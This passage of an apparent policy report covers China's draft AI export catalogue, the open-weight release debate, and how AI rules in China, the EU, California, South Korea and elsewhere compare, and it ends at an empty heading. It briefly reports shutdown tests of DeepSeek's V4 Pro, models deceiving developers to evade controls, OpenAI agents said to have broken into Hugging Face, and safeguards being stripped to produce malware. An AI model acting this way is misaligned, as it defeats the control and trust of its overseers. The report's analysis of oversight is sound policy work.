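| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training operations | Compute test | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey Willow's model | 3 trillion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| A slightly smaller version | 1.9 trillion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
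| A model that uses every parameter | 600 billion | 600 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Below |

A company could avoid the size test by making its model smaller, and the smaller version would probably be nearly as good as the original. The last model takes ten times as much computing as the first but has a fifth of the parameters. Neither computing nor parameter count directly measures what a model can do, which is presumably why the ministries added the ranking.

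South Reviews lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, so it falls below the size limit, even though the magazine ranks it among the world's top ten models.

The ranking is the closest of the three to what the government cares about, but also the hardest to apply. Leaderboards measure different skills, and the magazine's account doesn't name one. A model can also drop out of the top ten during a negotiation because an American company has released two better ones. This helps exporters because old models lose their restricted status without anyone amending the catalogue. The fixed thresholds will become outdated if developers keep building larger models, although the ministry promises to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

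### Agents, hacking tools and chips

The draft has separate tests for agents. According to South Reviews, a company would need a licence to export agent technology that meets the conditions in any one row of this table.

| Ability | Scale | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in splitting the task; at least 90% of subtasks succeed |
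| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work at the same time | They take no more than twice as long as a single agent and are consistent at least 85% of the time |
| Use of tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools | Picks the right tool at least 90% of the time; at least 90% success when combining three or more |

The draft moves an agent from the restricted list to the prohibited one if it meets all of a second set of conditions. These cover high-performance agents that are specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The same software could therefore be exported with a licence if it manages a hotel's bookings, but not at all if it is mainly for running a power grid.

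These numbers are less precise than they look. An agent may pick the right tool 95 percent of the time for office errands and 60 percent of the time for laboratory work, so the result depends on who chooses the tasks. Twenty subtasks also isn't many for an agent that can take hundreds of steps in an hour, so this threshold could soon cover ordinary commercial agents if the ministries keep it. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm who joined the discussions on the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical criteria had changed over several months to keep up with the industry, and that companies now want clearer instructions on how to apply them.

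The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and changing it to avoid detection, but would allow exports of AI technology for finding software flaws under licence. The ministry says attack tools could harm critical infrastructure, defence systems and core government networks if "non-state actors" or malicious organisations obtained them. Defenders also search for flaws, and a complete ban would stop a Chinese security company from selling its scanner to a hospital in Malaysia.

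The distinction applies less clearly to general models. A good programming model can write malware if somebody gets past its safeguards, as CAICT found when it tested 15 of them. If "technology for generating malicious code" included every such model, the prohibition would cover most of the industry. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export, so it must mean something narrower. Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which would help it argue that its model falls outside the category.

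Chips and computing clusters appear only on the restricted list. The entries include the design of AI processors and the fast connections between chips or machines in a large cluster. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs for "2.5-dimensional" and three-dimensional AI chips, in which engineers place components side by side on a shared base or stack them. Chinese companies have good reason to work on these designs because packaging can partly make up for less advanced factories. Analysts told the newspaper that China once depended on imported technology but now exports it as well, so it has more to lose.

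### What counts as an export

The Ministry of Commerce mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Giving a customer in Brazil a model's weights transfers the technology, but letting that customer use a Chinese chatbot does not, because the model stays on the company's servers.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Is it a technology export? | Treatment in the draft |
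|---|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, an app, a website or subscription software | No | No licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No | No licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Yes | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | Licence |
| Publishes it as open source | Yes | Automatic licence |

An ordinary licence takes time because China's regulations on technology trade require the exporter to get a letter of intent from the commerce authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with the buyer. The exporter applies for the licence itself after both sides have signed a contract. With an automatic licence, the ministry says, a company can basically export as soon as it has filed the paperwork.

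The exemption for APIs protects the main business of companies that sell their models abroad. It also leaves a gap, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing. The ministry's explanation refers only to restricted models, which leaves unclear whether a company could offer foreigners an API to a model that the draft would prohibit exporting because it was trained on core data. The category of lightweight versions also needs a clearer definition, because a phone that runs a model without an internet connection must hold the model's weights.

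DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) forecasts clearer restrictions for Chinese AI companies expanding overseas. Companies could find these easier to deal with than the uncertainty Manus faced when the government intervened after its deal was public. But a foreign bank that wants to run a closed Chinese model on its own computers, perhaps to keep customer data private, might have to wait for officials in Beijing to approve the export.

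### Are open weights still free to leave?

The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. South Reviews concludes that Kimi K3, the open version of Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4 Pro are outside the controls for this reason, even though each meets at least one of the three tests. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu can't rely on this exclusion. It could sell access to ERNIE but would need a licence to install the full model for a foreign customer.

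The exclusion can't cover a model that nobody has published yet. For future releases, companies would depend on the automatic licence, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) notes. If Grey Willow publishes its 3-trillion-parameter model, the steps would probably be these:

1. While the catalogue is a draft, Grey Willow registers the release and then publishes the weights. DeepSeek and MiniMax appear to have done this in October.
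2. Once the catalogue takes effect, it applies for an automatic licence first.
3. After publication, the weights are in the public domain. A company in Brazil can download and install them without asking anyone in China.

Chinese companies have continued to publish their models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce now learns about covered releases in advance. If it later wanted to stop one, it could remove open-source releases from the automatic scheme and require an ordinary licence. The ministry has assured companies that it won't be slow, but that assurance is weaker than a right to publish.

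The arrangement makes little sense as a measure against misuse. Grey Willow would need an ordinary licence to install its model at one foreign hospital, but only an automatic one to publish the same model for anyone to use, including criminals. The ministry's answers mention no safety test as a condition for the automatic licence. They also don't exclude flaw-finding tools from it, so a company might be able to publish a tool that it would struggle to sell to a single foreign customer. The final catalogue could still prevent this.

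Publishing models while restricting their export makes much more sense as industrial policy. A private deal can give one foreign competitor an advantage, while a public release gives every competitor the same model and advertises its Chinese developer.

### The case for publishing

Open weights help Chinese companies win users. Anyone can try the model without paying the developer, adapt it to a local language and run it on their own machines. This particularly helps developers that are short of chips, because users supply the computing. Some users will later pay for the developer's hosted version or build products around its models, but others never will, which makes publication an expensive form of marketing.

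Publishing models also brings China influence. If programmers in Indonesia or Kenya build their software on a Chinese model, Chinese formats and design choices can become standard there. The ministry links openness to helping the global South develop its own AI, and promises extra support for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's technical thresholds with the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which proposed controls on advanced chips and some model weights according to the country of destination. The comparison makes China look somewhat better than it should, because special support for members of a Chinese-led organisation is also a way of treating countries differently.

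The commentary is more convincing when it argues that public weights let more people inspect a model. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one costs far less. With the weights, a university or a foreign government can look for dangerous behaviour, repeat another group's experiment and develop its own safeguards. Outsiders testing a closed model depend on the access the company grants. Yuyuan Tantian concludes that control by a few leading companies isn't the only way to make AI safe.

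In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, came to a similar practical conclusion. It advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, because it found too little evidence that they added enough danger beyond that of closed models and the internet. The reasoning is still useful, but it concerned models far less capable than those of 2026.

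Inspecting published weights also has limits. The weights are billions of numbers that no one can simply read, so having them doesn't mean understanding them. Tests that outsiders run after a release come too late to prevent it. A developer could get much of the same benefit by giving several independent groups the weights in confidence a month before release.

### The case for holding back

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If a tester discovers that a hosted model explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer can block such answers the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer can release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous version will keep it and can remove its safeguards.

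British researchers made this argument before Chinese models were among the best. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that the risks of publishing some future models could outweigh the benefits. They suggested releasing models gradually and giving selected researchers access, to keep some of the advantages of openness.

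Similar warnings have come from inside China, including from TC260, the Tongji University scholars and Moonshot. The debate over open models is therefore taking place within China as well as between China and the West.

One reply, which underlies DeepSeek's release tiers, is that a model adds little danger if criminals can already download a more dangerous one. This argument fails for the first open model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It is also weak for hacking, because an attacker may need only a few days' lead. Defenders have to test a fix and install it on every machine, which may take months at a hospital with old equipment.

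Most Chinese releases so far, including V4 Pro, probably fall on the safe side of this line. MiniMax's M4 is closer to it, and MiniMax alone decided which abilities to hold back from the public version.

The automatic licence would give the government a practical way to check such decisions. Before a release, the Ministry of Commerce could ask for tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks when its safeguards are removed, and send doubtful cases to a laboratory with the expertise to assess them. Models well below the danger level could still be released within days. The checks would slow companies somewhat, and officials might be tempted to use the delay to favour particular companies. But they would connect the export rules to the risk of "improper diffusion", which the ministry gives as one of its reasons for the rules.

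## How do Chinese requirements compare with those elsewhere?

China's draft export catalogue would control models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. California and South Korea use the same threshold to decide which developers must manage the most serious risks of their models. China has no binding safety duty of this kind. Its AI rules apply mainly to services the public can use, and the required tests focus on the text those services produce.

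The European Union regulates both public services and powerful models, and its AI fines can be much larger than China's. Britain has no comparable law, but a government institute there tests models for dangerous abilities.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main binding rules for chatbots and general-purpose models. The California column describes SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The South Korean column describes the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026.

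| | China | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Offering a general-purpose model; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Offering generative AI or AI for "high-impact" uses; extra duties from 10²⁶ operations |
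| Who tests | The company or a testing firm; the CAC reviews the results | The developer; the EU's AI Office can run its own tests | The developer | The developer, which reports to the science ministry |
| What they test | 31 kinds of risky content, and refusals | For the largest models: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, threats to rights | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | For the largest models: risks over the system's whole life |
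| What becomes public | A list of registered services, without test scores | A summary of the training content | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | Notices and labels that identify AI |
| Incidents | Companies must report illegal output; a voluntary guide covers AI emergencies | Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents without undue delay | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developers of the largest models need a system for handling incidents |
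| Penalties | Suspension or removal of the service; large fines only under older laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

China has the strictest market-entry rules of the four. A company must complete registration before it launches a public chatbot. In the other three, developers can release a general-purpose model without government approval.

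China's registration tests and California's risk assessments hardly overlap, so a model could easily do well on one and badly on the other. A Chinese test could catch a chatbot that insults an ethnic group or supports independence for Taiwan. A Californian assessment covers whether the model could act dangerously outside its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

California relies most on public disclosure. Large developers have to publish their own safety rules, and the state attorney general can sue those that break them. Anyone can therefore compare what a company promised with what it did. In China, the public can check whether a service has registered, but not how well it did in the tests.

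The EU's fines rise with a company's turnover, so a developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined €300 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation. Fines are a poor measure of how strict China is, though, because removal from the app stores could put a start-up out of business.

### Duties for models in the European Union

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties have applied since August 2025.

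The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the duty to notify begins when the developer knows it is building such a model. Officials can therefore learn of a model before its release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception.

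Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation rules, but not if they pose systemic risk. Under China's draft export rules, by contrast, an open release gets an easier licence than a private installation abroad.

Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, including two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

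The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

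These powers are strong in law, but the AI Office has few people to use them. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026). The office also depends on what developers disclose. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 第一财经 reported. An open letter summarised by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results. Without it, a developer could under-report its computing and avoid the stricter duties.

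### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which would otherwise have begun to apply in August 2026:

- Rules for systems in sensitive fields, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027.
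- Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.
- Companies that already had generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

The amendment kept the duties for general-purpose models and added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans have been in force since 2 December 2026. An open-ended image generator can violate them if such output is foreseeable and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

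The Omnibus relaxes some regulation, but it also gives the AI Office new powers. When an AI system and its underlying model come from the same provider, the Office can now inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

EU lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for market supervision, according to 第一财经. The EU wrote companies' duties before the standards were ready. China tends to work in the opposite order. Its registration procedure was already running when GB/T 45654-2025 became a national standard, and the committee can revise that standard without a new law. The Chinese order is faster, but it gives the public and the legislature less influence over what companies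 must do.

### California and Washington

Unlike China's rules, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, secures its models' weights and uses outside testers.

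The law also requires developers to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro wouldn't count, because the testers set out to provoke the behaviour, but a similar event during ordinary work might.

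One weakness of SB 53 is that each company chooses its own thresholds, so a developer can comply by publishing lax rules and following them. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The US federal government has no equivalent law. Qiao and colleagues list memoranda on how federal agencies should govern AI, and a standards initiative on agents from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models. Developers work with CAISI voluntarily. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order can't repeal those laws, but it makes companies less certain how long they will last. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. A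 new federal AI law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

An American developer's duties can depend heavily on which state's law applies, whereas China's 2023 Measures apply throughout the mainland.

### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models but doesn't regulate them. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and can't stop a release. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to Qiao and colleagues. Open-weight models are easier for the institute to test because it can download them without asking the developer. It has tested at least one non-Western model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.

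Britain has a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but developers have no general duty to submit their models. China has a compulsory registration procedure, but it doesn't include such tests. A Chinese version of the British institute would be much more powerful if the CAC could refuse registration based on its results.

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines parts of the European and Californian approaches. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label the output. Additional duties apply to AI for "high-impact" uses, including healthcare, energy and loan decisions. The duty to manage safety risks applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint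 a representative.

The South Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect. Even then, a fine of 30 million won would have little effect on a large company, so compliance will depend mostly on officials' orders and companies' wish to stay on good terms with those officials.

Japan has the lightest approach of the countries with a national AI law. Its 2025 act promotes AI research and use and contains no fines. The government gives detailed advice in its AI Guidelines for Business, updated in March 2026. Singapore also relies mainly on voluntary tools, including a "sandbox" in which companies and testers try out ways to evaluate generative AI. Singapore and the United States have mapped their voluntary AI frameworks onto each other, so a company can see which steps satisfy both.

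### One model under four sets of rules

Grey Willow, the fictional start-up, has a 3-trillion-parameter model that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Suppose the company has never trained anything larger and wants to offer this model as a text chatbot in all four places.

- China: the size of the model doesn't matter for registration. Grey Willow needs to register the service and label its output because the public can use it. If it publishes the weights, the export rules apply too.
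- European Union: the training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so the model presumably poses systemic risk. Grey Willow must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. It must also tell users that they are dealing with AI.
- California: the training is about a ninth of the SB 53 threshold, so that law doesn't apply. A separate law, AB 2013, requires Grey Willow to publish a summary of its training data if Californians can use the model.
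- South Korea: the model is below the threshold for the safety duties. Grey Willow must still tell users about the AI and label what it generates. If it sells the model to hospitals for use in treatment, the high-impact rules may apply as well.

The European result is close. With 27 trillion training tokens instead of 30 trillion, the main training run would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and the model would probably be almost as capable and dangerous. But Grey Willow couldn't safely rely on this reduction, because the EU also counts later training, such as practice on tasks.

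### Why the triggers catch different systems

A threshold for training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, while a test of public access indicates how many people its output will reach.

A small chatbot that took 10²² operations to train and has two million Chinese users would have to register in China because it could spread rumours or political messages. California's SB 53 would not cover it, and in the EU it would probably face only transparency rules, since the Commission uses 10²³ operations as a rough lower limit for general-purpose models.

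If a laboratory trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and used it only for its own research, China's 2023 Measures wouldn't apply, because the public would have no access to it. California's SB 53 would apply even if the laboratory never released the model, so its trigger would be the useful one if the model learned to copy itself to other servers.

Both triggers can miss a third system, a model that a company trains with little compute on a stronger model's answers and sells only to a few business customers. Such a model could still be very good at hacking. The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

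The number of users is a sensible trigger for misinformation rules but a poor one for biological weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause harm. China could keep registration and add a trigger for powerful models. Its ministries have already defined such models in the export catalogue, using a compute threshold and a ranking by ability. They could use the same definition to decide which models need safety tests before anyone in China or abroad uses them.

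Requirements have converged most on labels for AI-generated content. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and the EU's rules on machine-readable marks and deepfake labels took effect eleven months later. Officials in both places want people to be able to recognise synthetic images and trace their origin.

### How prepared are 24 countries?

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published a comparison of how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI. Qiao and colleagues led the study. The researchers looked at six dimensions:

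- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring, warning and response
- accountability, including for agents and open models
- international coordination and capacity building

These contain 22 indicators, which the researchers assessed through 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Each indicator gets a grade of S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. The grade depends on meeting specific conditions, so many minor points can't make up for a missing essential. The study counts an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. It doesn't combine the grades into a national score or ranking.

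About two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Around 40 percent had such arrangements for responding to and learning from incidents, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About a fifth had them for deployment controls, which include approval before launch, limits on what a system may do and ways to withdraw it. Many governments have thus written standards without making sure that they would hear of a dangerous failure or could stop it.

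The discussion of the results covers groups of countries rather than China individually. China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries, which as a group did reasonably well on institutions and monitoring but less well on accountability and international coordination. Under the published conditions, a country gets an S for laws and policies if it has binding AI rules, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical principles and a penalty or similar decision against a specific product. Ministry rules count, so China appears to meet every condition without a general AI law.

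China also has a good case for an A on deployment controls. A country can earn it by requiring approval or filing, having a way to suspend a system, and having suspended or restricted one since 2024. But a registration system can meet these conditions even if its tests leave out biological weapons. The case is weaker for incident reporting, where an A requires a legal duty to report AI incidents specifically. China's guide to AI emergencies is voluntary, and the study doesn't count general cybersecurity rules.

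The method also penalises secretive governments and those with poor websites, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU law, so they aren't three independent examples. With only 24 countries, reclassifying one shifts a percentage by about four points.

The source also matters, because the World Internet Conference (2026) calls itself an international organisation but has its headquarters in Beijing, and China's national computer emergency team was one of its founders. The writing group came from Chinese universities, Beijing-AISI and the conference itself. Foreign experts contributed, and one of the three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. The study publishes the conditions for each grade, which makes it easier to check than most such comparisons, and it doesn't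 rank countries, which removes one temptation to favour China. Another Chinese-made governance index ranks countries and puts China second, as the title of China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* indicates.

### Could countries accept each other's tests?

A company that sells the same model in several countries would like to test it only once. That would require countries to recognise each other's test results, and Zhou Bowen of TC260 has asked them to explore doing so. Qiao and colleagues recommend starting with shared methods and joint tests, and moving gradually towards recognition.

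A regulator can accept foreign test results as evidence much more easily than it can accept a foreign approval, because it still makes its own decision. DeepSeek's risk policy covers nearly the same dangers as the EU's code of practice, so Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro could be useful to the AI Office. The office would learn very little about these dangers from a CAC registration certificate.

Standards bodies have begun to compare their work. CAICT and the International AI Governance Association produced a joint survey of global AI standards in November 2025, according to SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*. But two laboratories following similar standards could still reach different results. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most existing standards for managing AI risks were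 written for narrow systems, and that scientists haven't reached a stable consensus on frontier models. The same problem would arise between Britain and the United States.

Requirements on political content are the hardest to reconcile. Under the Chinese standard, certain views about Taiwan count as a safety failure. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it counted repeating the Chinese Communist Party's narratives against them. The same answer could pass the Chinese test and count against a model in CAISI's, and better test methods wouldn't change that. Countries could leave such questions out of any agreement and recognise each other's test results only on shared dangers. A company would still need a separate political test for China, but it wouldn't have to repeat its tests for cyberattacks.

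Anyone can download V4 Pro and test it without guardrails, while a Chinese laboratory can usually test a closed American model only through the interface customers use. American developers are unlikely to give a Chinese state laboratory more access than that. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request access to a model, but if the Commission wanted to run a closed Chinese model's weights on its own computers, the developer might need an export licence from China's Ministry of Commerce. Testing through an API would avoid the need for a licence but would be less thorough.

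The EU would also have to trust that a Chinese tester could publish a bad result about an important Chinese company, and CAICT's ties to the industry make this hard. Concordia AI's unflattering figures on DeepSeek are better evidence that one could, though DeepSeek paid for the work. Chinese regulators also have reason to doubt American testers, who work for a government that treats China's AI as a rival. The AI Act allows testing bodies from outside the EU to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement with China would be difficult to negotiate while each side regards the other's AI as a security risk.

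Open-weight models are the best place to start comparing test results. Britain's institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the same shutdown test on identical copies of V4 Pro and compare their results without revealing any company's secrets. If the results differed, they could look for the cause in their prompts, software or scoring. They would have to be more careful with tests about biological weapons, because the questions themselves can contain dangerous information.

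## What does China want from international AI governance?

Chinese leaders say they want AI to stay under human control and poorer countries to share in its benefits. They also object when other countries withhold technology on grounds of national security. In 2026 China led the founding of an international AI organisation and resumed talks on AI with the United States. Most cooperation on AI needs political agreement, though Britain and China could compare shutdown tests without settling any larger dispute.

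### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi Jinping set out China's position on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He asked how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to ethical problems, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the gap between countries widens. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, followed these questions with four "observations":

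1. Openness: countries should encourage open source and share technology, so that every industry can benefit from AI.
2. Control: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response should keep AI "always under human control".
3. Culture: AI should not erode the differences between civilisations, and its values should come from those that humanity shares.
4. Global governance: countries should align their rules and technical standards, recognise the role of the United Nations and help the global South build its own AI capacity.

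A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. But the remarks are very general. Xi proposed no limits on what companies may build and no tests that models should have to pass.

Right after the call for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He didn't name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target. The objection is in tension with China's own policy. Xi's concept of national security is broad enough to include technology, and the export rules China proposed three months later would restrict the most capable models, though without singling out any country.

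### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy signed. The reported founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela.

WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries use AI, through training and access to computing power and data. Neither Xi's speech nor Graylin and colleagues mention any power to make binding rules, inspect models or penalise members. WAICO's first work programme should show whether it intends to write technical standards. These could matter more than formal powers, because if a member's ministries and universities learn to build AI systems to Chinese standards, changing to another supplier later will be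 expensive.

WAICO invokes the principles of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. The UN has its own process and held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. There, Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a global fund for AI skills, data and affordable computing, which is close to WAICO's agenda. He also attended the signing in Shanghai, so the UN's leadership evidently doesn't treat WAICO as an enemy.

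Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the collection's section on WAICO, describes two interpretations of it. In one, China is setting standards and creating dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding. In the other, WAICO does work that the UN also wants done, and the two could combine their programmes. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intent and the second is right about what WAICO will do, so he advises Western countries to seek observer status instead of staying away.

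WAICO's agenda also matches what many governments want. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN dialogue, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. A government with few AI engineers is likely to be much more interested in a Chinese offer of training than in a proposal on loss of control.

Xi made three specific offers to other countries for the next five years:

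- 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the Arab League
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI

The training offer is modest, at about eight places a year for each country if 130 countries shared them equally. MAZU's flood warnings may do more good, since they can help people who never use a computer. The commercial benefits could be larger still, because China's Ministry of Commerce has promised extra support for technology exports between WAICO members.

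### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round was planned but did not take place after Donald Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

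Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials initially gave the idea of AI talks with the US "a cold shoulder". They were unhappy about export controls, but came to see that the world expected the two strongest AI powers to lead and that they would give up little by talking. In 2026 the push for talks again seemed to come from Washington. Trump's officials had mocked AI safety until Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find and exploit software flaws.

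Trump and Xi then met three times in seven months. The two governments' accounts of the results differ.

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI | Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on "guardrails" |
| Washington, September | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for AI incidents |
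| Shenzhen, November | Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for human control of AI | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after the May summit, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. In September the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still uses "AI".

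The first session took place shortly before the September summit, during trade negotiations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The link to trade gives the AI dialogue regular meetings and senior attention, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in both sets of talks. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt talks on AI safety. Trade negotiators also don't test models, and Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results.

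It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a separate session. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

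The military agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. So far the evidence for it is Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report contains only Xi's general call for human control. Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, which does not rule out autonomous weapons in smaller ones.

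### What the incident channel could do

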